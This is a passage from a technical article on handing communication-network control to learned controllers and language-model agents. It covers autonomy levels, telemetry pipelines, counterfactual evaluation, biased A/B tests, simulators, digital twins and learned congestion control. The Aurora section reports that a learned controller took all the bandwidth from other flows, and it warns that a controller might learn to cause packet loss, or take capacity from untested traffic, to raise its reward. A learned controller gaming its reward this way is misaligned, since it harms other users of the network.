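# Delegating Control of Communication Networks to Machine Learning Systems

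## How networks are controlled, and why operators want to delegate

Communication networks carry data between phones, computers and data centres. The companies that run them, called operators, must constantly decide how fast a computer may send data, which route its traffic takes, how much power an antenna puts out, and what to do when a cable breaks. For most of the history of networking, engineers either made these decisions themselves or wrote fixed rules for the equipment to follow. Operators are now handing some of these decisions to learned controllers, which are programs that learn from data or trial and error which actions to take. They have also begun to use language-model agents, which are large language models that read network data and use tools over several steps to find a fault or make a change.

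### Forwarding and control

Data crosses a network in packets, small chunks that each carry the address of their destination. When a packet reaches a router, the router looks up the address in a table and sends the packet out on the matching link. This step, called forwarding, happens millions of times a second and involves almost no judgement. The judgement is in deciding what the table contains, which is the job of control.

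In a traditional network, each router works out its own routing table by exchanging messages with its neighbours. Software-defined networking, which spread from the late 2000s, moved that job to a central program with a view of the whole network. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) treats this separation of control from forwarding as the foundation for later automation, because it let software change the network's control in one place. Mobile networks are divided similarly. A base station passes a phone's data over the air, while separate logic decides which cell (the area one radio channel covers) should serve the phone. The antennas, the base stations and their software make up the radio access network.

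### The closed loop

The usual description of automated control comes from *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003). A manager program monitors some equipment, analyses the measurements, plans a change and executes it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge at each step. It then monitors again, which closes the loop. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses this feedback to distinguish open-loop from closed-loop automation. Open-loop automation runs a predefined procedure whatever the result, while in closed-loop automation the measured result can trigger a correction. For example, a script that restarts a faulty device every night is open-loop, but it becomes closed-loop if it also checks whether the errors stopped and tries something else when they did not.

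Networks run many such loops at once, at very different speeds. One of the fastest is congestion control, which sets how fast a sender transmits data over a shared path. The sender transmits, waits for the receiver's acknowledgements, and slows down if packets go missing or the acknowledgements come late. The loop is too fast for a person to take part in, since each turn takes roughly one round trip, which is well under a millisecond inside a data centre and a hundred milliseconds or more between distant continents.

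Radio settings and routes change over seconds to minutes. When a phone moves, the network hands it over from one cell to the next. Typically the phone sends a report once a neighbouring cell's signal is stronger than the current cell's by a set margin, and the network then decides whether to move it. *Handover Configurations in Operational 5G Networks* (Ghoshal, Khan and colleagues, 2025) recorded 48,426 handovers over more than 15,000 km of driving across the United States, with phones on all three major operators. The median time between handovers was about 3 to 7 seconds, depending on the operator. The network handles each handover automatically, while engineers choose the margin and revisit it over weeks or months. Traffic engineering, which divides traffic among the available routes, commonly runs every few minutes.

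Network repairs take hours. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers start from a ticket with a vague symptom, such as higher delay between two regions. They sift through the alerts, decide which telemetry (measurements that equipment reports about its own state and traffic) to inspect, and probe the suspect paths. They repeat these steps until they find the cause.

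Configuration changes can take even longer to judge. *Chroma* (Ge, Ge and colleagues, 2023) used data from a large American mobile operator that records performance indicators for each cell every 15 minutes. To tell whether a change had helped, the paper still compared the seven days before it with the seven days after, because traffic follows a weekly pattern.

### State, action, reward and policy

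Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, uses a few terms that a simple example can make clear. Suppose an operator has two links between two cities. The northern link can carry 10 gigabits per second, the southern link can carry 5, and customers are sending 9.

The *state* is what the controller observes, here the demand and the load on each link. The *action* is what it can change, here the share of traffic sent north. The *reward* is a number that scores the result. A simple choice is minus the utilisation of the busier link. Sending everything north fills the northern link to 90%, and an even split fills the southern link to 90%, so both score −0.9. Sending two thirds north fills both links to 60% and scores −0.6, the highest possible score. The *policy* is the rule that turns any state into an action.

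Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, because an action can affect later rewards as well as the immediate one. The total is usually r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy also depends on what the reward leaves out. The score above does not include delay, so a controller trained on it would send a third of the traffic south even if the southern route were twice as long.

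This example does not require machine learning, because two thirds is the right share at any level of demand. For a whole network, an ordinary optimisation program can minimise the sum, over all links, of a function that rises steeply as a link fills. In *Why (and How) Networks Should Run Themselves*, Feamster and Rexford (2017) use this sum as an example of a goal that operators should be able to state directly. They argue for learning in problems with no such formula, such as predicting how a search engine's response time will change when someone moves a cache, a store of frequently requested data.

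Trial and error works much better in a fast control loop than in a slow one. A sender that adjusts its rate twenty times a second collects more than 1.7 million results a day, while a cell where each change needs an undisturbed week yields about fifty a year. Ge and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning does not transfer easily to configuring mobile networks because there are too many settings, each trial takes days to assess, and a bad trial degrades service for paying customers. Their program instead learns from changes that engineers had already made.

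### Degrees of delegation

Delegation gives a system authority to act, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish three forms of it. The system may suggest a change for a person to make, prepare a change and wait for a person to approve it, or act alone within a scope that someone has authorised. In the two-link case, a controller with the same policy could display a suggested split, hold the new split until an engineer accepts it, or immediately apply any split that keeps both links below 80%.

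Operators more often talk about autonomy levels. TM Forum, a telecoms industry body, grades autonomy from 0 to 5. According to Telecoms Tech News (2026), the grade depends on who handles awareness of what is happening, analysis of why, the decision, its execution, and the intent, which is the goal the other four serve.

| Level | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Helps with monitoring; people carry out every task |
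| 1 | Assisted | Runs repetitive sub-tasks that people set up in advance |
| 2 | Partial | Runs closed loops for some equipment under certain conditions |
| 3 | Conditional | Also senses changes in its surroundings and adjusts to them in some domains |
| 4 | High | Handles awareness, analysis, decision and execution in selected scenarios; people share in setting the goal |
| 5 | Full | Handles all five, including the goal, in all scenarios |

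The scale resembles the one for self-driving cars. Each grade applies to a scenario, which is one kind of operation in one part of a network, such as fault management in the radio access network. People misread a grade as covering the whole network, much as they misread the grades for cars. The Level 4 validation that NBN Co, an Australian operator, earned in June 2026 covers only its handling of atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service.

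Zhang and colleagues doubt that a single scale can describe these systems, because a more capable system does not necessarily have more authority. Ordinary congestion control, for example, follows a simple rule but acts on its own, while a language-model agent may diagnose a subtle fault but have no authority to change anything. Zhang and colleagues therefore profile each system separately on how it decides, how it adapts, what information it has, what it is allowed to do, and how it exchanges goals and evidence with people.

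### The ambition since 2001

The wish to remove people from the control loop predates most of the methods now in use. In its 2001 *autonomic computing* manifesto, IBM called complexity the largest obstacle facing the computer industry. It proposed machines that manage themselves, much as the involuntary nervous system regulates the body. Scientific American's *Autonomic Computing*, which covered the manifesto, noted less agreement on the solution than on the problem. In 2003, Kephart and Chess described how such systems could be engineered, and they expected adoption to be gradual. Software would first collect information for administrators, then advise them, and only later make and carry out lower-level decisions as people came to trust it. Network operators are now attempting a similar progression.

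Also in 2003, David Clark and colleagues proposed a "knowledge plane" for the Internet. It would operate alongside forwarding and control, keep a high-level model of what the network was supposed to do, and use it to detect faults and repair or explain them. The proposal was more a research agenda than a design, but it brought learning and reasoning into discussions of network architecture.

Mobile operators took a more practical route. In 2007 their alliance, NGMN, published the *Informative List of SON Use Cases* for self-organising networks (SON). Korhonen, writing for the mobile standards body 3GPP, sorts the resulting functions into self-configuration, self-optimisation and self-healing. Self-configuration, for example, lets a new base station download its settings when it powers up, while its neighbours adjust to it.

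Self-organizing network (SON) systems have been less autonomous than their name suggests. *Auric* (Mahimkar, Sivakumar et al., 2021), a study by AT&T staff, reports that engineers still write the rule-books that SON follows. The software can install a default value and check that a setting lies within its permitted range, but it cannot determine the best value in that range.

Feamster and Rexford write that software-defined networking made networks programmable and centralized their control, but that control programs still had to gather their own data and install low-level rules, and that real networks remained too complicated to describe with neat equations. Measurement and control were separate systems, so the operator had to connect them. Feamster and Rexford proposed a "self-driving network", in which a stated goal determines what to measure, infer and change, and control relies on learning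 from data about the whole network.

Six years later, Gupta, Durairajan and Willinger, who organised a workshop on the idea, reported in *Special Issue on The ACM SIGMETRICS Workshop on Measurements for Self-Driving Networks* that practical, deployable designs were still scarce. Researchers lacked labelled data, could not show that their models would work on other networks, and had no clear way to test them safely under real conditions.

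### Is complexity outgrowing people?

Operators have commercial reasons to delegate control. *AI in the evolution of Autonomous Networks*, a white paper from the standards body ETSI (Forbes, Licciardi and colleagues, 2025), cites a questionnaire in which the main operators looked to Level 4 autonomy for large cost reductions, better sustainability and new services to sell. These reasons would hold even if engineers were coping well, but the more common public argument is that engineers cannot keep up, or soon will not be able to.

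Much of that argument is assertion. Kephart and Chess wrote in 2003 that systems would soon be too complex for even the most skilled people to install and maintain. *On Analyzing Self-Driving Networks* (Yaqoob, Usama and colleagues, 2018) opens by saying that growth in users and devices is putting significant stress on human-run management. Telecoms Tech News made much the same claim in August 2026. People have kept running ever larger networks in the more than twenty years since the 2003 prediction, so repeating it is not enough to support it.

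The number of settings on a base station is the most common evidence offered for delegating control. *Machine Intelligence Techniques for Next-Generation Context-Aware Wireless Networks* (2018) gives about 1,000 for a typical 3G node and 1,500 for a 4G node, and says a 5G node will likely have 2,000 or more. The paper gives no measurement to support the first two figures, and the third is a forecast.

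Counts from actual systems vary widely. Mahimkar and colleagues analysed more than 3,000 settings on each of roughly 400,000 radio channels in a large American 4G network, which is already above the forecast for 5G. Only 65 of those settings took values from a range and needed regular tuning. The rest took values from short fixed lists, which a rule-book could handle. Ge and colleagues count hundreds of tunable settings per cell for both 4G and 5G. *BLINC* (2026) reports about 70 for an open-source 5G base station. These counts cover different things, so comparing them by generation shows no trend.

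Even sixty-five settings came to more than 15 million individual values across the network, and one setting alone took 200 different values. Settings also interact. Their names and structure differ between vendors, so Mahimkar and colleagues had to treat each vendor's equipment as a separate problem. Ge and colleagues list around thirty hardware versions for 4G and seventeen for 5G, along with nearly forty software versions.

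Handover settings offer a rare comparison over time, with mixed results. In 2018 Deng, Peng and colleagues collected configurations from more than 32,000 cells run by 30 operators and found them extremely complex and diverse. Ghoshal and colleagues found that 4G had become more complex since then, with some settings taking tens of different values, while most 5G settings took fewer than ten. Between 2022 and 2024 the operators had also stopped adjusting their 4G handovers and were converging on common values for 5G. People seem to be managing to keep the younger system in order. But 5G was still being built out, mostly on top of 4G, and combining the two had created kinds of handover that neither generation has alone.

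The rate of configuration changes is better evidence of strain. In a year of data, Ge and colleagues found that nearly 90% of changes fell within a week of another change on the same cell. When service then improves or worsens, engineers can't easily tell which change was responsible. Weather, foliage and software upgrades make this even harder. Engineers can therefore keep making changes while learning little from them.

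There are fewer usable numbers for alarms and incidents. Telecoms Tech News says that an operator's equipment raises more alarms in a day than a control room can meaningfully read, but gives no figure. Wang and colleagues report that a single incident commonly produces hundreds of alerts. Citing a paper about Alibaba Cloud, they also report that large providers resolve more than 200 incidents a week by hand, or about thirty a day. That is a heavy load, but without staff numbers or figures from earlier years, it doesn't show that the load is becoming too much for the staff.

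One result suggests that engineers choose these settings fairly well. Mahimkar and colleagues built a program that recommends values for the 65 tuned settings based on similar channels nearby, and compared its recommendations with the values already in use. They matched 96% of the time. Where they differed, the engineering teams judged the recommendation better in 28% of cases, or about 1% of all the values. The test could not detect mistakes the engineers had made everywhere, because the program learned from their choices.

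Slides by Bolun Zhang (2026) say that manual tuning is still the dominant practice in radio networks, and that it strongly favours safe settings and leaves most possible configurations untried. On this account, engineers can still manage complex networks, but the complexity makes them cautious. Most of the lost performance may be in the configurations they haven't tried, so nobody has measured it.

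### Automation as a source of complexity

Operators must also manage the controllers they add. According to a white paper by Forbes and colleagues, about half of operators cite difficulty integrating the layers of an autonomous network and the lack of a clear path to a Level 4 architecture as main obstacles. They also note that staff often do not know how to handle the new tools, and use them rarely and poorly. Belter and Głąbowski raise the deeper problem that controllers can conflict. One that saves energy and one that raises data rates can each work correctly but together make the service worse, because both act on the same equipment. A network with ten controllers has forty-five pairs that might interfere.

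Some evidence suggests that operators should simplify their networks before delegating control to machine learning. Ghoshal and colleagues found that only 13% to 31% of the reports phones sent about signal conditions led to a handover, depending on the operator. The rest were overhead from overly aggressive settings, and the obvious remedy is to request fewer reports, which doesn't require machine learning. Operators can evidently make such cuts, since one type of report that had triggered 30% to 41% of handovers from 5G to 4G in 2022 had almost disappeared by 2024. Feamster and Rexford agree that networks must change to become easier to manage, but add that researchers have been saying so for years while falling further behind.

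Using the same settings everywhere would make networks easier to manage, but more than 60% of the configuration changes that Ge and colleagues studied had different effects in different places. In one case, engineers made the same increase in signal strength at three base stations. Data rates rose at the rural site, where coverage had gaps, stayed level at the urban one, and fell at the suburban one, probably because of interference from neighbouring cells. A single national value for that setting would serve some of those customers worse.

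## The data, simulators and digital twins that controllers learn from

A learned controller can adapt to local conditions, such as interference around a suburban base station, only if the operator's measurements capture them. It also needs examples of what happened after different actions, and a working network produces far fewer of these than measurements of local conditions.

### From a counter to a decision

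A base station divides its channel into small blocks of time and frequency. To measure the share of a cell's radio capacity in use, it counts the blocks it assigns to phones and exports the total at the end of each reporting interval. Routers count bytes and lost packets in much the same way. Older routers report the counts when a collector requests them, often every five minutes, while newer ones can stream them every few seconds.

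The interval over which load is averaged limits what a controller can learn. A link that runs at half its capacity for 15 minutes has the same average load as one that is full for half that time and then idle, but only the second is likely to delay packets.

Switch memory limits how finely traffic can be measured. Chris Misa writes, in a workshop paper collected by Gupta and colleagues, that one switch can process several terabits per second, while a typical programmable switch has around 10 megabytes of fast memory. At one terabit per second, that memory would hold 80 microseconds of traffic. Switches therefore keep counts instead of packets, and some save more space with a "sketch", a table in which different traffic flows may share a counter. A sketch's counts are approximate, and their error depends on how many flows arrive, which engineers cannot know in advance.

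Even if each channel were measured only once every 15 minutes, a network of 400,000 radio channels, like the one Mahimkar and colleagues analysed, would produce about 38 million readings a day for each indicator.

A collector stores each reading with a time and a cell identifier. Software then removes duplicates, marks gaps so that missing readings are not mistaken for zeros, and looks up the cell's hardware and frequency in an inventory. The cleaned readings become features, the numbers a model takes as input. In *Mobile Network Control with a World Model*, Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues (2026) used six months of data, about 650,000 sector-hours, from 150 sectors of a live 4G and 5G network, where a sector is the area that one side of a base station covers. Their features include the utilisation, data rate and traffic volume of each frequency band, the time of day, and which bands were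 asleep to save energy. They rescale the measurements to a common range and give the model the last 48 hours. The model predicts the following hours under a proposed action, and a planning program uses the predictions to choose which bands to switch off.

### The analytics function of the 5G core

In 5G, part of this pipeline follows a standard. The Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF) belongs to the 5G core, the central software that admits phones, tracks their location and sets up their connections. Under the specification ETSI published in May 2024, the NWDAF subscribes to events from other core functions and takes data from the operator's management systems. A coordination function (DCCF) can handle the requests so that two users of the same data don't have to collect it separately, and a repository (ADRF) can store the results. Within the NWDAF, one component (MTLF) trains models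 and another (AnLF) runs them.

The NWDAF outputs either statistics about the past or predictions. *Enhanced Open-Source NWDAF for Event-Driven Analytics in 5G Networks* (2026), for example, describes a version that predicts which cell a phone will move to next and how the number of active users will change. Other core functions and the management systems, not the NWDAF itself, decide how to use the predictions and act on them.

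The specification also allows for predictions that change their own outcome. Suppose the NWDAF predicts congestion in a cell, and another function moves users elsewhere in response. The congestion never comes, so a useful prediction looks wrong. The function that acted can therefore flag that its action may have affected the result. The flag helps with scoring the prediction, but it cannot show what would have happened without the action.

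Many operators do not yet have the standalone 5G core that the NWDAF belongs to. In Heavy Reading's *5G Core Operator Survey* (2025), 35% of operator respondents said their company had one running nationwide, and another 20% expected to by the end of that year. These figures do not show how many operators use the NWDAF, or for what. *Towards Network Data Analytics in 5G Systems and Beyond* (2025) reviewed more than 70 articles and found that the available datasets had confined most research on the NWDAF to a few methods and uses.

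### Why plentiful data can mislead

Networks suit machine learning because they provide constant feedback, operators can express many goals as numbers (delay, lost packets, energy used), and a simulator can test many candidate controllers under the same conditions.

Faults are harder to learn from because someone has to record what caused each one, and researchers have no way to do this at scale. Faults are also rare. If one cell-hour in 10,000 contains a fault, a model that never predicts one is useless but would still score 99.99% on the accuracy measure in the NWDAF specification, which is the share of predictions that are correct. Operators need to count missed faults and false alarms separately.

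Much of the data is also not ready for machine learning, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*, a 2026 article on a report by the mobile industry's research arm. The article notes that many operators have put their network data in large central stores, but that the streams remain fragmented across systems. The report urges operators to clean up their inventories as well as their telemetry. If a technician replaces an antenna and nobody updates the inventory, a model will attribute the new antenna's performance to the old type.

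Models also go out of date as traffic, equipment and user behaviour change, a problem known as drift. 3GPP's *23.501 v20.2.0*, a newer description of the 5G system, lists reporting falling model accuracy as one of the NWDAF's functions. An operator can respond by retraining on recent data, which helps if the network has changed, but that data still comes from whichever controller was running at the time.

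### What the old controller never tried

A log contains the results of only those actions that the old controller took. Bouton and colleagues describe a common energy-saving rule that lets spare frequency bands sleep only between 1 and 7 a.m. Logs made under that rule include many examples of a band switched off at night but none in the afternoon. A model trained on these logs can learn to predict afternoon traffic very well from the time and the recent load without learning what switching off a band then would do.

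Bouton and colleagues saw this happen with their live data. When they used a standard model to predict the load on a band that had been put to sleep, the prediction was close to the load in the log, even though a sleeping band carries no traffic. They corrected this by predicting the on/off state with a separate model and setting the load to zero whenever the band was off. This worked because engineers already knew the right answer. Nobody had a similar rule for how users' data rates would change, so they could not estimate that effect. Instead they assumed the worst case, in which all the displaced traffic would move to one other band in the same sector.

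A video streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores each chunk at several qualities. An adaptive bitrate algorithm chooses the quality of each chunk to keep the picture sharp without stalls. Engineers often test a new algorithm by replaying download speeds recorded in old sessions and calculating when the video would have stalled. This method assumes that the download speeds would have been the same whatever qualities the algorithm chose.

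*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) shows that this assumption fails. A connection starts slowly while it probes for free capacity, so small chunks tend to download at lower average speeds than large ones. Suppose a path can carry 4 megabits per second, but each download transfers nothing in its first second. The old algorithm requested a 4-megabit chunk, which took 2 seconds, so the logged speed is 2 megabits per second. The new algorithm would have requested a 16-megabit chunk. At the logged speed, replay predicts that this chunk would take 8 seconds to download, but it would actually have taken 5. If the viewer had 6 seconds of video buffered, replay would wrongly predict a stall.

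CausalSim tries to infer the hidden condition of the path, which the algorithm's choices do not affect. It needs data from a trial that randomly assigned each session to one of several algorithms. In the simplest case, speed is *a* × *u*, where *a* depends on the chunk size and *u* on the path. The data include each session's speed for only one chunk size, but random assignment gives every algorithm a similar mix of paths, so the average *u* is about the same in each group. If sessions with small chunks average 2 megabits per second and those with large chunks average 3, then *a* is 1.5 times as high for large chunks. A session that ran at 4 megabits per second with small chunks would therefore have run at 6 with large ones.

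Real paths are less tidy, so the full method uses three neural networks. An extractor estimates the path's hidden condition from the logged action and speed. A discriminator tries to guess from this estimate which algorithm handled the session. Under random assignment the true condition holds no clue to the algorithm, so a successful guess means that the estimate still contains the algorithm's influence. A predictor then calculates what a different action would have led to under the same condition. Training reduces

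prediction error − κ × discriminator's error,

where κ sets how much weight the method gives to hiding the algorithm's identity. The discriminator itself trains to make its error as small as possible.

Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on Puffer, a public streaming service for research, using 56 million video chunks from more than 230,000 sessions. They hid one algorithm's data and used sessions from the other algorithms to predict its stall rate, the share of time viewers spend waiting. CausalSim's predictions were off by 2% to 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for ordinary replay and 29% to 187% for a neural network trained without the correction.

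The researchers then used CausalSim to tune an existing algorithm called BOLA1, evaluating more than 150 candidates in two days, and ran the best version on Puffer. Replay had predicted that this version would stall more than a rival, BBA. CausalSim had predicted the opposite, that BBA would stall 58% more, and with real viewers BBA stalled 43% more. This is good evidence that the correction can reverse a wrong conclusion, although it comes from one algorithm on one service. Because of drift in Puffer's viewers and their networks since the first trial, the researchers could compare the algorithms with each other but could not check the predicted stall rates directly.

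The method has stricter requirements than replay. It needs data from a randomised trial, which an operator that has always used a single rule does not have. It also requires the hidden conditions to be independent of the action, so it cannot predict how a new route would affect video speeds, because the new route would have different conditions.

Causal correction does not always help. In about 30% of the comparisons on Puffer, where the old and new algorithms made similar choices, the uncorrected neural network did slightly better than CausalSim. *Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different method, in tests that combined real traces with model-generated outcomes. Its causal correction helped when conditions in the logs differed greatly from those in deployment, but a simple method using the raw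 data did better when the difference was small.

### Trials on a shared link

An operator can try a new controller on a random share of live traffic and compare the results with the rest, instead of estimating what the controller would do. This A/B test works well when neither group affects the other. That condition fails on a congested link, where the groups compete for the same capacity.

Let *N*(*p*) be the average result for traffic under the new controller when that controller handles a share *p* of all traffic, and let *O*(*p*) be the average for traffic still under the old one. An A/B test measures *N*(*p*) − *O*(*p*), often with *p* at 1% or 5%. The operator wants to know *N*(1) − *O*(0), the effect of switching all traffic to the new controller.

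*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the result of an A/B test can differ from the effect of applying the change to all traffic. In a laboratory, ten applications shared a 10-gigabit link, each using either one or two connections. The link's capacity was split evenly between connections, so an application with two got twice the data rate of an application with one. Every possible A/B test would have favoured two connections. But when all ten applications used two, each got the same rate as when all used one, and the share of data they had to resend tripled. Another experiment compared the congestion control methods BBR and Cubic. Whichever one ran on 10% of the connections appeared far better, although the two performed equally well when every connection used the same one.

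The main experiment took place on Netflix's network. Netflix had capped its video bitrates during the COVID-19 pandemic and congestion had fallen, but an A/B test of the cap showed no such benefit. The company had two 100-gigabit links to the same internet provider, both regularly congested at peak hours. Over a week of baseline measurements, the links were similar on most measures, including throughput (the data rate that sessions achieved). Netflix then capped 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other for five days, covering about 14 million sessions.

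Throughput was 12% higher for the capped majority on one link than for the uncapped majority on the other, because the cap had relieved congestion for everybody on the mostly capped link. Uncapped sessions on that link gained even more, 16%, which made the capped sessions look slow by comparison. Within each link, capped sessions had about 5% lower throughput than uncapped ones, so either A/B test alone would have suggested that the cap did harm. The two tests also showed the minimum round-trip time getting worse, by 5% and 12%, while the comparison between links showed a 24% improvement.

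Few operators could repeat this design, since only these two of Netflix's thousands of such links were suitable. Spang and colleagues recommend a switchback experiment instead, which moves nearly all the traffic on a link between the old and new methods, for example a day at a time in random order. They simulated one by selecting days from the Netflix data, and its estimates agreed with the paired-link results within their margins of error. A before-and-after comparison was less reliable because weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic.

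The same bias can affect training. If a controller learns on a small share of the traffic and its reward measures only that share, it can increase its reward by taking capacity from the rest of the traffic.

### Simulation and emulation

A simulator lets engineers test a new controller on all the traffic without risk to customers, but the results depend on which details of the network it includes. It represents the network in software and advances a virtual clock from one event to the next. An emulator instead runs real networking software in real time over artificial links, so it includes more detail but is harder to scale up.

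*Emulation vs Simulation* (Valentine, Mazilu and colleagues, 2026) compared emulation with simulation for congestion control over low-orbit satellites. These satellites move at about 7.5 km per second, so a connection's route, delay and capacity keep changing. The study's starting simulator, OMNeT++ with its INET library, lacked pacing and RACK, two mechanisms that Linux computers use. Pacing spreads packets out instead of sending them in bursts, and RACK uses timing to detect lost packets.

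To measure the effect, they ran BBRv3, a recent version of BBR, over an emulated path and a simulation of the same path while varying capacity, delay and loss rate. Adding pacing to the simulator brought its results closer to the emulation's, but the two still diverged when packets were lost. Adding RACK closed much of the remaining gap. A simulator can therefore implement the congestion control algorithm correctly and still give wrong results because of the software around it.

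Orca, the learned controller in the comparison, was harder to reproduce. Its efficiency was similar in simulation and emulation, but when two senders shared a path, it divided capacity much more fairly in simulation. According to the paper, a likely cause is that the simulated Orca had been retrained with a different learning algorithm, so the difference may not come from the simulator itself. Even with the same algorithm and random seed, small numerical differences between computers can cause training to produce a different policy.

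Simulation also makes large, slow models look better than they are, because the virtual clock stops while the controller calculates its next action. In a real network, a model that needs 10 milliseconds to calculate an action on a path with a 20-millisecond round trip acts on information that is half a round trip older than it was in training. Valentine and colleagues recommend training in simulation, where experience is easy to generate, and evaluating under emulation.

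Emulation also has limits. Measuring too often disturbs the system, so the paper's experiments recorded data rates every 100 milliseconds and the sender's internal state every 10 milliseconds, which can hide very short bursts. Identical runs give slightly different results, so engineers have to repeat them and compare averages. Satellite companies also keep their routing and handover rules private, so both environments contain guesses about the network they imitate.

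### Building a digital twin

Unlike a general simulator, a digital twin represents one particular network and changes as that network changes. Engineers build one by combining an inventory of the equipment and its settings with a model of how traffic and radio signals behave, then adjusting the model until its output matches recent telemetry. They must then keep updating the twin with new measurements and configuration changes, or it will gradually stop matching the real network.

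Bouton and colleagues' simulator illustrates the matching step, although it is not a full twin. It has seven sites in a regular hexagonal layout and 2,000 simulated users. Physical models estimate the signal from each cell to each user, and the software calculates load and data rates from those estimates. The Ericsson team took daily traffic patterns from a live network and scaled them until the spread of loads across cells resembled that in the live network. The overall traffic is therefore realistic, but the simulator does not reproduce any actual street or mast.

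The simulation also leaves out a safeguard that lets a real base station wake a sleeping band within seconds if demand jumps. In the simulation, the band stays off for the rest of the hour. Live data was also noisier than simulated data. The model design that predicted best in simulation was no more accurate than a standard design on live data, though it still responded better to proposed actions.

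Errors and gaps in a twin's data carry over to the twin. If the inventory lists the wrong antenna, so does the twin. If telemetry arrives every 15 minutes, the twin cannot track handovers that happen every few seconds, and its load data may be 15 minutes old. Belter and Głąbowski list synchronisation, data management and modelling among the main obstacles to using twins in practice. They also note that a twin can predict the effect of an action but does not determine whether a controller should be allowed to take it.

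A close match with recent telemetry shows that a digital twin can reproduce the network under its current controller. It is weaker evidence that the twin can predict how the network will behave under a new controller, which is useful because it will act differently. An operator can learn how far to trust the twin by recording its prediction before each real change and comparing it with what happens, starting with changes small enough to reverse.

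## Learned control of sending rates, video quality and routes

Researchers have built learned controllers that set sending rates, choose video quality and divide traffic among routes. All three tasks provide plentiful feedback. Engineers already have simple rules or exact calculations for them, and these work well enough to be a demanding baseline.

### Aurora and the congestion control problem

Most computers send data with TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable delivery. Linux by default pairs it with Cubic, a congestion control rule that raises the sending rate until a packet is lost and then cuts it sharply. This wastes capacity when packets are lost for reasons other than congestion, such as a phone changing cells.

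Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained a controller called Aurora that can often distinguish packet losses caused by congestion from random ones. Only losses from congestion rise with the sending rate, so recent rates and losses help indicate the cause.

Aurora divides time into short intervals and keeps the rate fixed during each one. It then calculates three numbers from the acknowledgements:

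- the latency gradient, which is how fast the delay is rising or falling
- the latency ratio, which is the average delay in this interval divided by the lowest average so far on the connection
- the sending ratio, which is packets sent divided by packets acknowledged

None of these is an absolute speed or delay, so a policy trained on slow links has a chance of working on fast ones. A small neural network takes the three numbers for several recent intervals and outputs a single number, *a*. The new rate is

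old rate × (1 + 0.025*a*) if *a* is zero or more,

old rate ÷ (1 − 0.025*a*) if *a* is negative.

If Aurora is sending 400 packets per second and its neural network outputs 2, the new rate is 400 × 1.05 = 420. An output of −2 would give 400 ÷ 1.05, or about 381. The factor of 0.025 keeps the steps small so that the rate does not fluctuate sharply.

In training, the reward was

10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss,

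with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. Suppose the link can carry 400 packets per second, the delay without a queue is 0.1 seconds, and the queue has room for 40 packets. Sending at 400 earns 4,000 − 100 = 3,900. At 420, the link still delivers only 400, the full queue adds another 0.1 seconds, and about 4.8% of packets go missing, so the reward drops to about 3,705. Sending at 381 earns about 3,710. The reward therefore favours a rate that just fills the link.

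A sending rate that is too high may look good at first because a queue takes time to build. When Jay and colleagues set the discount factor γ to zero, so that only the immediate reward counted, Aurora failed to learn a useful policy. It learned fastest with γ at 0.99.

Aurora was trained in a simulator with one sender on links of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second. In emulation, it nearly filled links of up to 128 megabits per second, more than twenty times the fastest in training. It did poorly when the link's delay was only 1 millisecond, because real packet processing added about a millisecond of noise that the simulator had left out.

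Training with a single sender also did not reward Aurora for sharing. If two senders split the example link evenly, each gets a reward of about 1,900, while one that takes the whole link gets 3,900. *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (Liao, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested several Aurora flows, or streams of packets, on an emulated 80-megabit link and found that an Aurora flow would leave the others no bandwidth. Jay and colleagues had warned that a controller trained alongside TCP might even learn to cause packet loss so that TCP would slow down and free some capacity.

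Aurora is now mainly of historical interest. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) left it out of their comparison of newer schemes, noting that it had performed poorly in their earlier tests when flows competed.

### Four ways to learn to share

Senders using conventional TCP can share a link fairly without exchanging messages. In TCP's classic form, each sender adds a fixed amount to its rate while all packets arrive, and halves the rate when one is lost. Suppose two senders have 80 and 20 megabits per second of a 100-megabit link. After a loss they halve to 40 and 10, and then each adds 25, reaching 65 and 35. After the next loss and recovery, they have 57.5 and 42.5. The shares converge because each halving also halves the gap between them, while the equal additions leave it unchanged, at least when both paths have the same round-trip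 time.

Orca leaves Cubic in place to try to keep this property. Cubic adjusts the congestion window, the amount of unacknowledged data a sender may have in transit, each time an acknowledgement arrives. According to *CCLab* (2026), a paper on testing congestion controllers, Orca's learned part periodically changes this window. For example, if Cubic has raised the window to 100 packets, the learned part might set it to 150, and Cubic would continue from there. Liao and colleagues argue that this can undo the fairness Orca inherits, because the learned part may cancel the cut Cubic makes after a loss.

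Sage learns from recordings of conventional algorithms, including Cubic, Vegas and a version of BBR. Some recordings show one flow under changing conditions, and others show a flow sharing a link with Cubic. Training scores the recorded decisions by their results, with a separate score for how fairly they shared the link with Cubic. This produces a new policy instead of a copy of any one algorithm. Recording many algorithms partly solves the problem of logs that contain only one controller's actions, but Sage still has few good decisions to learn from in situations that none of the recorded algorithms handled well.

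Liao and colleagues' scheme, Astraea, includes fairness in the reward. During training, several flows compete, each using a copy of the same policy. A central program monitors all of them and calculates a shared reward from throughput, delay, loss, and the fairness and stability of their rates. After training, each flow relies only on its own measurements.

PCC Vivace has no training phase. While sending, it tries slightly different rates and moves in whichever direction improves this score, which Liao and colleagues give as

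*x*^0.9 − 900 × *x* × (change in round-trip time per second) − 11.25 × *x* × loss rate,

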